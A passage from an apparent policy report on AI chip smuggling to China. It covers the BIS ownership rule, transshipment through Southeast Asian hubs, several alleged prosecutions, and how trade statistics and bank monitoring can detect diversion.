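The date of incorporation alone is also a poor guide. Many legitimate AI companies started after October 2022, when the first chip controls began and shortly before ChatGPT set off a boom in the industry, and older companies can act as fronts too. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, told The Wire China that some smugglers may run a legitimate trading company and discover that reselling chips is very profitable. Such a company has a real address, a history and perhaps a convincing website, so the size and type of the order may be the only warning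 sign.

### The 50 percent ownership rule

If a listed company sets up a subsidiary to buy for it, ownership rules are meant to apply the same restrictions to the subsidiary because of who owns it, even if officials haven't listed it yet.

The idea comes from financial sanctions. In February 2008 the Treasury's OFAC said that a company at least half owned by a blocked person was blocked too. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised that the rule did not apply when several blocked people together owned half a company but each held less than half. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) changed that by adding up their holdings.

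The rule that BIS issued on 29 September 2025, usually called the Affiliates Rule, uses the same threshold for foreign companies. It counts both direct and indirect holdings, and adds together those of different listed owners. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. BIS expected the rule and its related changes to add only 245 licence applications a year.

In a hypothetical case, Firm A is on the Entity List and owns 30 per cent of a company that wants to buy servers. Firm B, also on the list, owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary that owns 25 per cent of the buyer. Independent investors own the rest.

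The subsidiary is more than half owned by a listed firm, so the rule treats it as if it were listed and counts its whole stake:

30 + 25 = 55 per cent

The rule therefore covers the buyer. It would not if BIS counted only Firm B's proportional share of the stake, because 60 per cent of 25 per cent is 15 per cent, and adding that to the other 30 per cent gives 45 per cent.

The result changes sharply if Firm B sells part of the subsidiary.

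| Firm B's share of the subsidiary | Subsidiary's stake that counts | Listed ownership of the buyer | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 25 per cent | 55 per cent | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 55 per cent | Yes |
| 49 per cent | None | 30 per cent | No |

The last row follows from a feature of the Treasury's rule described by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. When blocked people own less than half of a company, its stakes in other companies do not count. BIS's wording leads to the same result. Firm B could take the buyer outside the rule by selling 11 per cent of the subsidiary to a friendly investor, while everyone involved carried on as before.

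The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The rule was due to return automatically after that, but on the last day of that period the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

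BIS gave no reason for the extension. But on the same day, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing was extending its own suspension for two months. China's Ministry of Commerce said this was part of implementing what the two countries had agreed in trade talks. The matching dates suggest that the Affiliates Rule has become part of the same bargaining.

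The suspension leaves a smaller gap for advanced chips than for other goods, because the headquarters requirement already applies to a Chinese company's subsidiaries worldwide, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would add most where ownership is mixed. In the example, neither Firm A nor Firm B owns a majority of the buyer, so even if both were Chinese, the buyer might have no Chinese "ultimate parent", although listed firms hold 55 per cent of it.

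### Where the ownership rule fails

Prosecutors name Ho and Li as Janford's owners and Hsu as Hao Global's, and their announcements do not mention a stake held by a listed company. The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, so it would not have applied to either American front company even if a listed company had owned a stake. A listed Chinese company could own an American firm outright without bringing it under the rule, although exporting the chips to China would still need a licence.

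A nominee, who holds shares in his own name on someone else's behalf, makes ownership hard to prove. The rule covers indirect ownership, but a seller who looks up the front company sees only the nominee. A private agreement that gives the shares or profits to a listed company may exist only in a lawyer's files.

A listed company can also keep its stake below 50 per cent and still control the buyer, for example by choosing its directors or being its only large customer. BIS treats a significant minority stake or a shared director as a red flag, which calls for more questions but does not automatically require a licence. It asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. A threshold of 25 per cent would cover the buyer in the example even after Firm B's sale, since Firm A alone owns 30 per cent. It would also cover more companies that listed firms do not control, and sellers would need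 more accurate ownership figures.

The rule relies on sellers to establish who owns their customers, which is a weakness when ownership registers are secret. If a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot find out how large that owner's stake is, the seller must determine the stake or apply for a licence, unless an exception applies. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29. According to BIS guidance quoted in the National Law Review's *BIS Expands Export Controls with New Affiliates Rule* (2025), a seller who goes ahead anyway may later be treated as having known about the violation.

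The duty therefore applies when an owner is partly hidden, but not when it is completely hidden. BIS tries to deal with this through strict liability, which means a seller can be penalised for supplying a company that turns out to be half owned by listed firms, even if the seller did not know. That gives sellers a reason to look harder, but it doesn't give them access to documents they have no right to see.

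Ownership has also become more important since November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries excludes qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. Exporters must report sales to these buyers. A front company in one of those countries now has a reason to claim an American parent, and the cases of Janford and Hao Global show that an American registration proves little. BIS could check the exporters' reports for parents that are new, very small or in an unrelated business.

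### What company registers reveal

Most American states let people form a company without naming its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to collect those names in a federal database. But in March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. Exporters could not have searched the database anyway, because Congress limited access to the authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks.

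Public access to ownership records varies abroad. Britain publishes the names of people who own or control more than a quarter of a company. In November 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a requirement that ownership registers be open to the public, so journalists and researchers usually have to show a legitimate interest to see them. In Hong Kong and Singapore, anyone can look up a company's registered shareholders, but only officials can see the records of who really controls it.

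Mainland China's public business records also name shareholders. Commercial databases once made these records easy to search from abroad, but in 2023 some Chinese data companies restricted access for foreign users. A seller can still ask the customer for an extract from the register, but then the customer controls what the seller sees.

Even an open register depends on companies giving it accurate information. It would have correctly shown Hsu as the owner of Hao Global, but Lenovo still would not have known who was paying him. An ownership register is most useful when the real buyer owns the front. If the front is an independent business working for a fee, its connection to the buyer appears in its payments and messages.

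### Finding links between companies

Investigators use network analysis to look for connections between companies other than shareholdings. They record a company's directors, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and suppliers, then search for other companies with the same details. Software can repeat the search for each company found and show whether a new customer is linked, directly or through other companies, to a listed party.

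On paper, a person called Wang Lei owned all of Fortune Global, a Hong Kong company. The Wire China found that someone had registered Fortune Global's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. A Fortune Global supplier had also described the company as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The two companies had no ownership link, so a search based only on shareholders would have missed the connection. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China.

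The finding is fairly strong because two different kinds of sources pointed to the same company. It is evidence of a relationship but doesn't prove who controlled Fortune Global, because an outside contractor might set up a website and a supplier might describe its customer wrongly.

A shared address can be much weaker evidence that two companies are linked, because thousands of unrelated companies may use the address of the same registration agent. BIS has put some addresses on the Entity List because of high diversion risk, including the addresses of firms that provide company secretaries, and sales to buyers there need a licence to the extent the list specifies. But in the Affiliates Rule, BIS declined to extend the restrictions to a subsidiary elsewhere just because its parent used a listed address. Sharing an unusual email domain or a private phone number is better evidence of a link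 than sharing a large office building.

Little public evidence exists on how accurately these methods find chip smugglers. The Wire China began with a name from a court case, so its success does not show how often the same search would find an unknown front or wrongly suspect an honest company. A fair test would give analysts a mix of known fronts and ordinary buyers, along with only the records that existed before the sales, and count how many fronts they missed and how many ordinary buyers they wrongly flagged. Without those figures, a match is better used to prompt more questions than to refuse a sale automatically.

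Lenovo could not have run the search on Fortune Global anyway, because Hsu had given Lenovo the name of a Thai company. Investigators had more information once they knew who had paid Hao Global.

Records can also disappear. The parent of Yuan's company listed Shengda as a major supplier in its 2022 accounts but has left suppliers' names out of its accounts since. After The Wire China contacted Shengda, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline. The reporters had an archived copy of Fortune Global's site.

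## How do transit countries hide a shipment's destination, and what can trade data reveal?

Janford's chips allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand, and Hao Global's first boards flew to Singapore before going on to Hong Kong. Sending goods through a third country like this is called transshipment. Most of it is lawful, and it provides much of the business of ports such as Singapore. But the stop also gives a smuggler a chance to replace the shipment's papers.

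### Why a hub is useful to a smuggler

Until November 2026, an American exporter could ship an H100 server to a company in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent was in China or another restricted country. Under the US rules, a shipment that only passes through Malaysia on its way to China counts as an export to China, so it needed a licence. But the papers for the first leg don't show the final destination. The invoice names a Malaysian company, the air waybill gives Kuala Lumpur as the destination, and no American official has to approve the shipment before the plane leaves.

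Servers also attract little attention in these countries. Malaysia exports well over $100 billion of electrical and electronic goods a year and is building data centres quickly, so stopping every pallet of servers would mostly delay honest companies.

The second leg starts with new shipping documents, which name a different company as the exporter and may describe the goods differently, as when the Hao Global group allegedly declared its chips as "adapters". The original seller takes no part in this. It may have proof of delivery, but if the delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse, the proof only shows that the servers reached a place where nobody will use them. The forwarder, the airline, the hub's customs service and the buyer's bank can each see part of what happens next.

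### Earthmade Computer

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California. Prosecutors charged him in a three-count indictment with conspiring to break export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, asked Lui and Earthmade for comment, and a phone call to the company reached a recorded message.

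The alleged scheme ran from 2023 through 2024. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), prosecutors say that Lui and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming end users and destinations that needed no licence. The servers then went to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and from there to China.

According to the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024, and they travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Their packing list indicated that they contained chips that could not go to China without a licence. In March, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

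Those servers cost about $281,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight H100s at the time. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 chips. This estimate is rough because the order may not have been typical. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, so even a case this large would be a small part of the trade.

A manufacturer that received one of these orders could have asked which data centre in Kuala Lumpur would run the servers, and then phoned it. Earthmade's bank had a different clue, because the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Customers normally pay shipping companies to move goods, so it is odd for a shipping company to pay a computer seller hundreds of times the cost of freight.

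If the allegation is true, the email gave a Malaysian official written notice of the diversion two and a half years before the indictment. Malaysia had no permit rule specific to AI chips at the time, so the official may not have seen a reason to act.

In a similar case in August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracing chips by radio, notes that investigators reconstructed both routes from shipping and payment records months or years after the shipments. Much of the evidence therefore existed while the shipments were under way, but it was in the files of different companies and governments.

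### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced on 14 July 2025 that all exports, transshipments and transits of powerful American AI chips required a permit, with immediate effect (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025).

The legal duty to report shipments is narrow. It comes from a catch-all clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods that are not on the country's control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause concerns weapons of mass destruction. That makes it a poor fit for a server that a Chinese internet company wants for a chatbot.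 Malaysia's directive on AI chips does cover complete computers as well as loose chips, according to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*.

A smuggler is unlikely to notify anyone, and a forwarder who suspects nothing doesn't have to. The notification rule is more useful after a customs officer has found something, because the officer can ask for the notification and treat its absence as a possible offence. The rule also makes a suspicious order harder for a forwarder to ignore. A stricter version would require a permit for every shipment, even when the exporter suspects nothing, but it would delay honest trade.

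By November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) and customs department were checking whether chips imported by the cloud company Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate had left the country again (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). A deputy minister then told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

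### Singapore's fraud cases and the 917 servers

Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police have instead charged people with fraud, alleging that they lied to the companies that sold them servers.

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the tip did not come from a foreign government. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day.

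Two of the three, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were senior officers of a group of companies called Aperia. In April 2026, prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to others. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) also describes money-laundering charges and an order preventing the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

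A leasing business is a convenient story because it explains why a little-known company needs so many servers. But a supplier could have asked to see the leases, or at least the contract with the data centre where the machines would run. The alleged use of several suppliers, as in the Janford case, also made it harder for any one of them to notice the total.

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors extended the case to Aperia's buyers, charging Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over 917 servers. From May 2024 to February 2025, the companies allegedly made 41 separate purchases from Aperia International, averaging about 22 servers each. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), prosecutors allege that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. The case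 returns to court on 4 January 2027.

Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, values the purchases at more than $100 million. That is about $109,000 or somewhat more for each of the 917 servers, well under half the price in the Earthmade order. Many of the servers may therefore have had fewer or less powerful chips, so it would be wrong to assume that each contained eight H100s.

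Prosecutors using fraud law have to show that someone lied to Dell, but not that a server reached China. This makes the cases easier to bring in a transit country, where prosecutors have evidence about the buyer but not about the final user. A conviction may therefore not establish where the servers ended up. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reports that the servers in the case went from Singapore to Malaysia and that their final destination was unclear.

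### The American licence requirement for five countries

The BIS rule requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026. It also restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made a conditional 30-day exception for goods already in transit and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

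The exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers lets an American cloud company keep adding chips to its Malaysian data centre without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve one.

The main change for a shipment like Earthmade's 27 servers is that an official sees the order before the servers ship. BIS can ask who will run them and where, and can refuse if the answers are poor. A smuggler can still lie on the application, but must now lie to an agency that can compare the application with others and ask the local government about it, rather than to a manufacturer that wants the sale.

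One reasonable objection to the choice of countries is that controls harm honest buyers, who vastly outnumber the alleged smugglers in Malaysia and Singapore. On 13 November, before BIS had filed the rule, bankers said that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The fear of controls was therefore enough to stall deals.

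The list also only partly matches the public evidence. The table compares the list with four American cases and leaves out Hong Kong because the US already treats it as China.

| Case | Transit places or false end users abroad | Does the new requirement cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Janford | Malaysia and Thailand | Yes |
| Hao Global | Singapore, Thailand and Canada | Yes, except Canada |
| Earthmade | Malaysia and Singapore | Yes |
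| Supermicro | Taiwan, among others | Not Taiwan |

None of the four involves Brazil or Indonesia. BIS may have unpublished evidence about them, or it may be trying to cover places smugglers could easily move to before they do. Requiring licences for Canada or Taiwan would be far more disruptive, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI servers.

Smugglers who can no longer ship through Malaysia may move their route to another country. Setting up a new company and finding a new forwarder is fairly easy, but finding another country where a large order of AI servers looks normal is harder. As BIS covers more of the hubs where such orders look normal, the next route becomes more likely to run through a country where they stand out, and trade statistics are one way to notice them.

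### Comparing two countries' figures

An international shipment should appear in two countries' trade data, as an export in one and an import in the other. Economists call a comparison of the two sets of figures mirror statistics. The United Nations publishes the data for most countries in Comtrade, a free database.

An analyst starts with a product code that both the seller's country and the hub use. The analyst takes the exports to the hub that the seller's country reports, adds a few per cent because import values usually include freight and insurance, and subtracts the imports that the hub reports. The size of the gap matters less than whether it has changed. A gap that has lasted ten years probably comes from differences in how the two countries count, while one that opens just after a new export control needs another explanation.

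The following invented figures show one country's server exports to a hub, in millions of dollars, before and after a control on sales to one of the hub's neighbours.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's country reports exporting to the hub | 200 | 1,120 |
| The same with 4 per cent added for freight and insurance | 208 | 1,165 |
| Hub reports importing from the seller's country | 208 | 465 |
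| Missing | 0 | 700 |

Exports to the hub have risen more than fivefold, and 60 per cent of the goods never appear in its import figures. Both facts are suspicious. The missing goods may have passed through a free-trade zone without formally entering the country, or gone somewhere else. An investigator would next ask the hub's customs service for the transit records of the largest shipments.

If the smugglers declared the servers honestly on arrival and lied only when they sent them on, the two countries' figures would agree. The surge would still be visible, and because AI servers need so much power, it could be checked against the hub's data centre capacity. At $280,000 each, $1,120 million buys 4,000 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they need 40 megawatts, not counting cooling. Suppose the hub's data centres added only 15 megawatts that year, again an invented figure. That is enough for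 1,500 servers, which leaves 2,500 without power. Those could be in storage while a data centre waits for its grid connection, so someone would have to check in person.

### Why honest trade also leaves gaps

Re-exports cause some of the worst mismatches in trade data, because countries usually record an import under the place where the goods were made and an export under the last destination the exporter knew of. If a company in Singapore sells a Taiwanese server to Malaysia, Singapore records an export to Malaysia, but Malaysia may record an import from Taiwan. Singapore's export then has no matching import, and the server seems to have gone missing. The same practice can hide a real diversion, since a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia may appear in Chinese statistics as an ordinary import from Taiwan.

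Company accounts are an even less reliable guide to where goods go. The Edge Singapore reported that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to Singapore, but a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Large customers often buy through a Singapore office and have the servers sent elsewhere.

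Differences in valuation produce smaller gaps. A trading company may buy a server for $280,000 and resell it for $310,000 while it is in the air, so one country records the first price and the other records the second. Timing also creates gaps, since the two countries record a shipment in different years if it leaves on 30 December and arrives on 2 January. This error cancels out when the analyst adds the two years together, and it should be less of a problem for servers than for sea freight because servers often travel by air.

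The biggest difficulty in tracing AI chips through trade data is that the product codes are too broad. Countries share the first six digits of a customs code and add their own. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers, from a small-office machine to a server with eight H100s. Boards with AI chips often travel under 8473.30, which also covers computer cases and memory modules. A surge in trade under either code may therefore have nothing to do with AI. The next edition of the shared codes takes effect in 2028, and until then countries could at least agree on matching national codes for AI servers.

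Value per kilogram can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary servers that share a broad trade code. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $281,000 it is worth over $2,000 a kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $400 a kilogram. If the average value per kilogram in a broad code suddenly jumps, AI servers are a likely reason. The test fails if the smuggler declares a low value, although a customs officer who opens the box could see that the value is too low for the contents.

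### What trade data showed about Russia

The best evidence on these methods comes from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned the sale of many electronic and industrial goods to Russia. Exports to some of Russia's neighbours then rose quickly.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a working paper for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, examined the growth in Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Some of it could have had innocent causes, such as Russians and their businesses moving there, so they compared exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the sanctions began. Exports of the sanctioned goods grew more, which is hard to explain without re-exports to Russia. The extra trade replaced only a small part of what the West had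 stopped selling to Russia directly.

In May 2023, the Financial Times used mirror statistics to examine trade with the same three countries. EU members had reported exporting about $2 billion of goods with both civilian and military uses to them, but the three countries had recorded only about half of that arriving. Later that year, the newspaper found a similar gap for Turkey, which reported sending Kazakhstan about $66 million of the goods that mattered most to Russia's military in the first nine months of 2023. Kazakhstan reported receiving about $6 million, a gap far too large for freight costs or late arrivals to explain.

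For the Emirates and Hong Kong, the strongest figures come from Russian customs records, which list individual shipments. The Free Russia Foundation, an opposition group based in Washington, found that exports of electronic parts from the Emirates to Russia rose about sevenfold in 2022, to $283 million. Nikkei found that about three quarters of the larger shipments of American-branded chips after the invasion came from Hong Kong or mainland China. Shipment records are much more useful than national totals because they name the sender and the buyer, so an investigator can trace a pattern directly to a company.

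Such records also show how well the whole system of controls worked. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova and colleagues at the KSE Institute in Kyiv found that Russia's imports of the goods most important on the battlefield came to about $8.8 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent below the pre-sanctions level. Some were Chinese products that had replaced Western ones, so not all of the recovery was diversion. Still, the figure is a warning about the November 2026 rule, because most of the goods kept arriving even though the allies had closed the direct route and could see many of the new ones in published data.

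The goods in the KSE study come from the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up together. The list has 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers, with integrated circuits in the top tier. A bank clerk or freight forwarder who knows nothing about missiles can compare the code on an invoice with the list, then check whether the customer is, say, a trading company founded in a transit country just after the invasion.

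### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips should be easier to follow than most goods on the Russian list. The parts found in Russian missiles often cost a few dollars, come from many manufacturers and pass through thousands of distributors, so nobody can visit every buyer. By contrast, Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, a limited number of companies build them into servers, and one server can cost as much as a house. Checking on a buyer by phone, or even flying to Kuala Lumpur to do it, costs very little compared with an order of 27 servers.

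AI servers and the boards inside them also have serial numbers. If investigators find a server in Shenzhen, the manufacturer can look up its first buyer, which is usually impossible with a cheap component. Smugglers can cover or remove a label, as the Hao Global group allegedly did, so the number is most useful when the seller has recorded it and someone can read it from the machine rather than the label.

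National trade totals are likely to be less helpful for detecting AI chip diversion than they were for detecting diversion to Russia. Kyrgyzstan is a small economy with little reason to import large amounts of advanced electronics, so a surge was easy to see. Earthmade's alleged $300 million over two years would be hard to notice in Malaysia's trade totals. Malaysia and Thailand also assemble electronics for export, so computers leaving either country are not suspicious in themselves.

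The shared list of customs codes does not work well for AI chips either. It already includes code 8471.50, which is a workable warning sign in trade with Kyrgyzstan but would flag many ordinary computers in trade with Singapore. A useful list for AI chips would have to specify models or a performance threshold, and sellers would have to state the chip's model or performance on the invoice.

China's customs service publishes totals instead of individual declarations, so researchers have no equivalent of the Russian records. Importers may also have reason to mislead Chinese customs, because Beijing has been restricting purchases of Nvidia chips. Investigators therefore have to rely more on records from the transit country. Import records of individual shipments were important in the Megaspeed investigation, and American officials have reportedly hidden tracking devices in a few suspicious deliveries.

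Governments could detect diversion much better than outside researchers by privately comparing their records of individual shipments. The United States and Taiwan know which servers left for Malaysia, and Malaysian customs should know which arrived and which left again. If the export papers included serial numbers, the three could match their records within weeks and ask about every server that had not arrived or had left again. This would probably have caught the 27 Earthmade servers if they left Malaysia under their real description, and would at least have shown them missing if they never formally entered. It would not catch a server that a Malaysian company imported honestly and sold to a neighbour a year later, and that then left the country declared as something else.

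## What can banks see in the payments?

Bank records show which company paid for a shipment, which may not be the company listed as the recipient in the export papers. In the case of ALX Solutions, a small exporter in El Monte, California, prosecutors allege that the payer and the recipient were different companies in different countries.

In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California alleges in *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that from October 2022 to July 2025 they sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence. A shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received no money from the companies to which it supposedly exported. Companies in Hong Kong and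 mainland China paid it instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

According to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, ALX had three known employees and apparently no website. In 2023 it allegedly told the server maker Super Micro that goods invoiced at more than $28.4 million were for a customer in Singapore. An American export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and the named customer did not exist at the address given.

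Geng and Yang entered no plea at their first court appearance, and the court scheduled their arraignment for 11 September 2025. The prosecutors' announcement, last updated in November 2025, records no plea or verdict, so the claims remain allegations. The BBC could not immediately reach lawyers for either defendant.

### Why the payer matters

A company that spends $1 million on chips usually expects to receive or resell them. The company named on the air waybill may just be collecting a fee for handling the boxes. If the two differ, the payer is often the better guide to the real customer.

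The payer is also harder to disguise than the destination. A smuggler can send servers to any forwarder willing to accept them. But for the payments to match the shipment, someone in Singapore has to open a bank account, explain the business to the bank and receive the real buyer's money, which creates records at a second bank.

But honest companies also pay for goods that go to someone else. A parent company may pay for its subsidiary's computers, and a Hong Kong trading company may buy a server in California and have it delivered straight to a customer in Malaysia. The alleged ALX pattern is more suspicious because it continued for 21 shipments and the recipients were shipping companies, which have little use for AI chips of their own.

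Banks could not have exposed the alleged Earthmade scheme just by comparing the country the money came from with the country the servers went to, because much of the money came from Malaysia, where some of the servers went.

An export declaration to the US government names the recipient of the goods and a wire transfer names the payer, but neither names both. Customs and the bank can therefore each see an ordinary transaction, and a mismatch between payer and recipient appears only when someone compares the two records.

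### How a bank notices a payment

When a company opens an account, the bank identifies it and asks what it sells, where its customers are and how much money it expects to receive. The answers form a customer profile. Suppose a computer exporter with three employees expects $200,000 a month from Singapore and Malaysia, and then receives $1 million from a company in mainland China. The payment fits neither the amount nor the countries in the profile.

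Banks look for such payments with transaction monitoring software, which compares each payment with the profile and with general rules, such as a limit on how quickly money may leave an account after it arrives. That rule might have flagged the $1.5 million that Hao Global received two days before it paid Lenovo the same amount. It would also flag many honest resellers, who often collect a customer's deposit before paying their own supplier.

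An analyst then reviews the alert and may search for the customer's website, check who owns the payer, and ask for the invoice and shipping papers. If the analyst finds a convincing explanation, he or she closes the alert. Otherwise the bank sends a confidential suspicious activity report to the Treasury's FinCEN and is not allowed to tell the customer about it.

A bank must file a report if it has reason to suspect, even without proof, that a transaction involves illegal funds, has no apparent lawful purpose or uses the bank to help commit a crime, including export control evasion. Under the Treasury's rule for banks, this duty generally applies to transactions of at least $5,000. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious facts. By then, the server may already be in Shenzhen, so a report is more likely to stop a repeat customer's later shipments than the shipment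 that prompted it.

Software designed to detect criminal money is also poorly suited to detecting chip diversion. A drug dealer needs to hide where cash came from, but a Chinese company buying servers may be spending legitimate revenue. American law still treats sending money into the United States to promote smuggling as money laundering, even if the money was legally earned. The bank therefore has to recognize that something is wrong with the purchase itself, which it often knows very little about.

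### What the bank cannot see

Banks know most about a purchase when they finance it. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents agreed documents, usually including an invoice and a transport document. Bank staff read these documents, so they can see a description of the goods, the recipient and the route.

In open-account trade, the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer. By a common industry estimate, about four fifths of world trade works this way. The bank gets no shipping papers unless it asks. It learns just as little when the buyer pays in advance, as Hao Global did with its deposit. In either case, the bank sees two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. A payment of $281,000 to a computer seller could be for one server with eight H100s or for 28 ordinary servers at about $10,000 each.

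FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, an analysis of reports on suspected evasion of export controls on Russia, confirms that banks know little about the goods. In most cases the transaction details did not specify the exact item. Bank staff usually worked out the customer's industry from its account information, invoices or their own research.

American banks can sometimes see payments between two foreign companies. If a Chinese company pays a Malaysian one in dollars, the money often passes through a correspondent account, which a foreign bank holds at an American bank to make dollar payments. The American bank sees the names in the payment message but has no profile of either company. If the buyer pays in yuan, the American bank doesn't see the payment. A Malaysian data centre could therefore resell its servers to a Chinese company for yuan without the sale appearing in any American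 payment record.

### Alerts and search terms

FinCEN and BIS began working together on this problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 they sent banks a joint alert with 22 red flags, and they added more in May 2023, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. They asked banks to include the term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any report about Russian evasion, so investigators can search for that term instead of reading every report that mentions electronics.

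A third notice, from November 2023, covers the rest of the world and has its own term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". It is the most relevant notice to chip diversion, because FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) includes AI chips and graphics processors among the goods that banks should scrutinise. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the term would lead to more investigations and Entity List additions (Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023)).

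Several of the notice's red flags appear in the chip cases, but each also has common innocent explanations.

| Red flag | Alleged example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The goods do not fit the buyer's line of business | Janford, named as an estate agency, bought AI chips | The company changed its business and kept its name |
| The recipient appears to be a trading or logistics company | ALX shipped to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | A forwarder is collecting goods for the real buyer |
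| Payments come from a likely transshipment point | Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade over $176 million | The buyer really is in Malaysia |
| The company has little or no web presence | ALX had no apparent website | A small supplier finds its customers in person |

The notice also warns about customers who refuse to give details of the end user. This warning would not have helped banks detect Hsu's scheme, because he readily gave Lenovo the names of two false end users. FinCEN and BIS accept that no single red flag is proof by itself and tell banks to consider all the circumstances.

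BIS gave banks more specific advice in October 2024. It reminded them that knowingly financing or servicing an unlawful export is itself a violation. "Knowledge" is defined as broadly for a bank as for a seller. BIS recommended checking customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and looking for red flags in completed transactions. It did not generally expect banks to check export payments before letting them through, except for certain especially sensitive names, including listed Chinese companies connected with supercomputers and advanced chips.

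That exception would catch a direct payment from one of those companies, but not one from a new front company. BIS's eleven red flags for advanced chips, published in May 2025, would not help because they concern sellers and data centres, and none is about the source of payment. A seller could ask who will fund an order, and a bank could ask a computer exporter for shipping papers when an unfamiliar Chinese company pays.

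### What the reports led to

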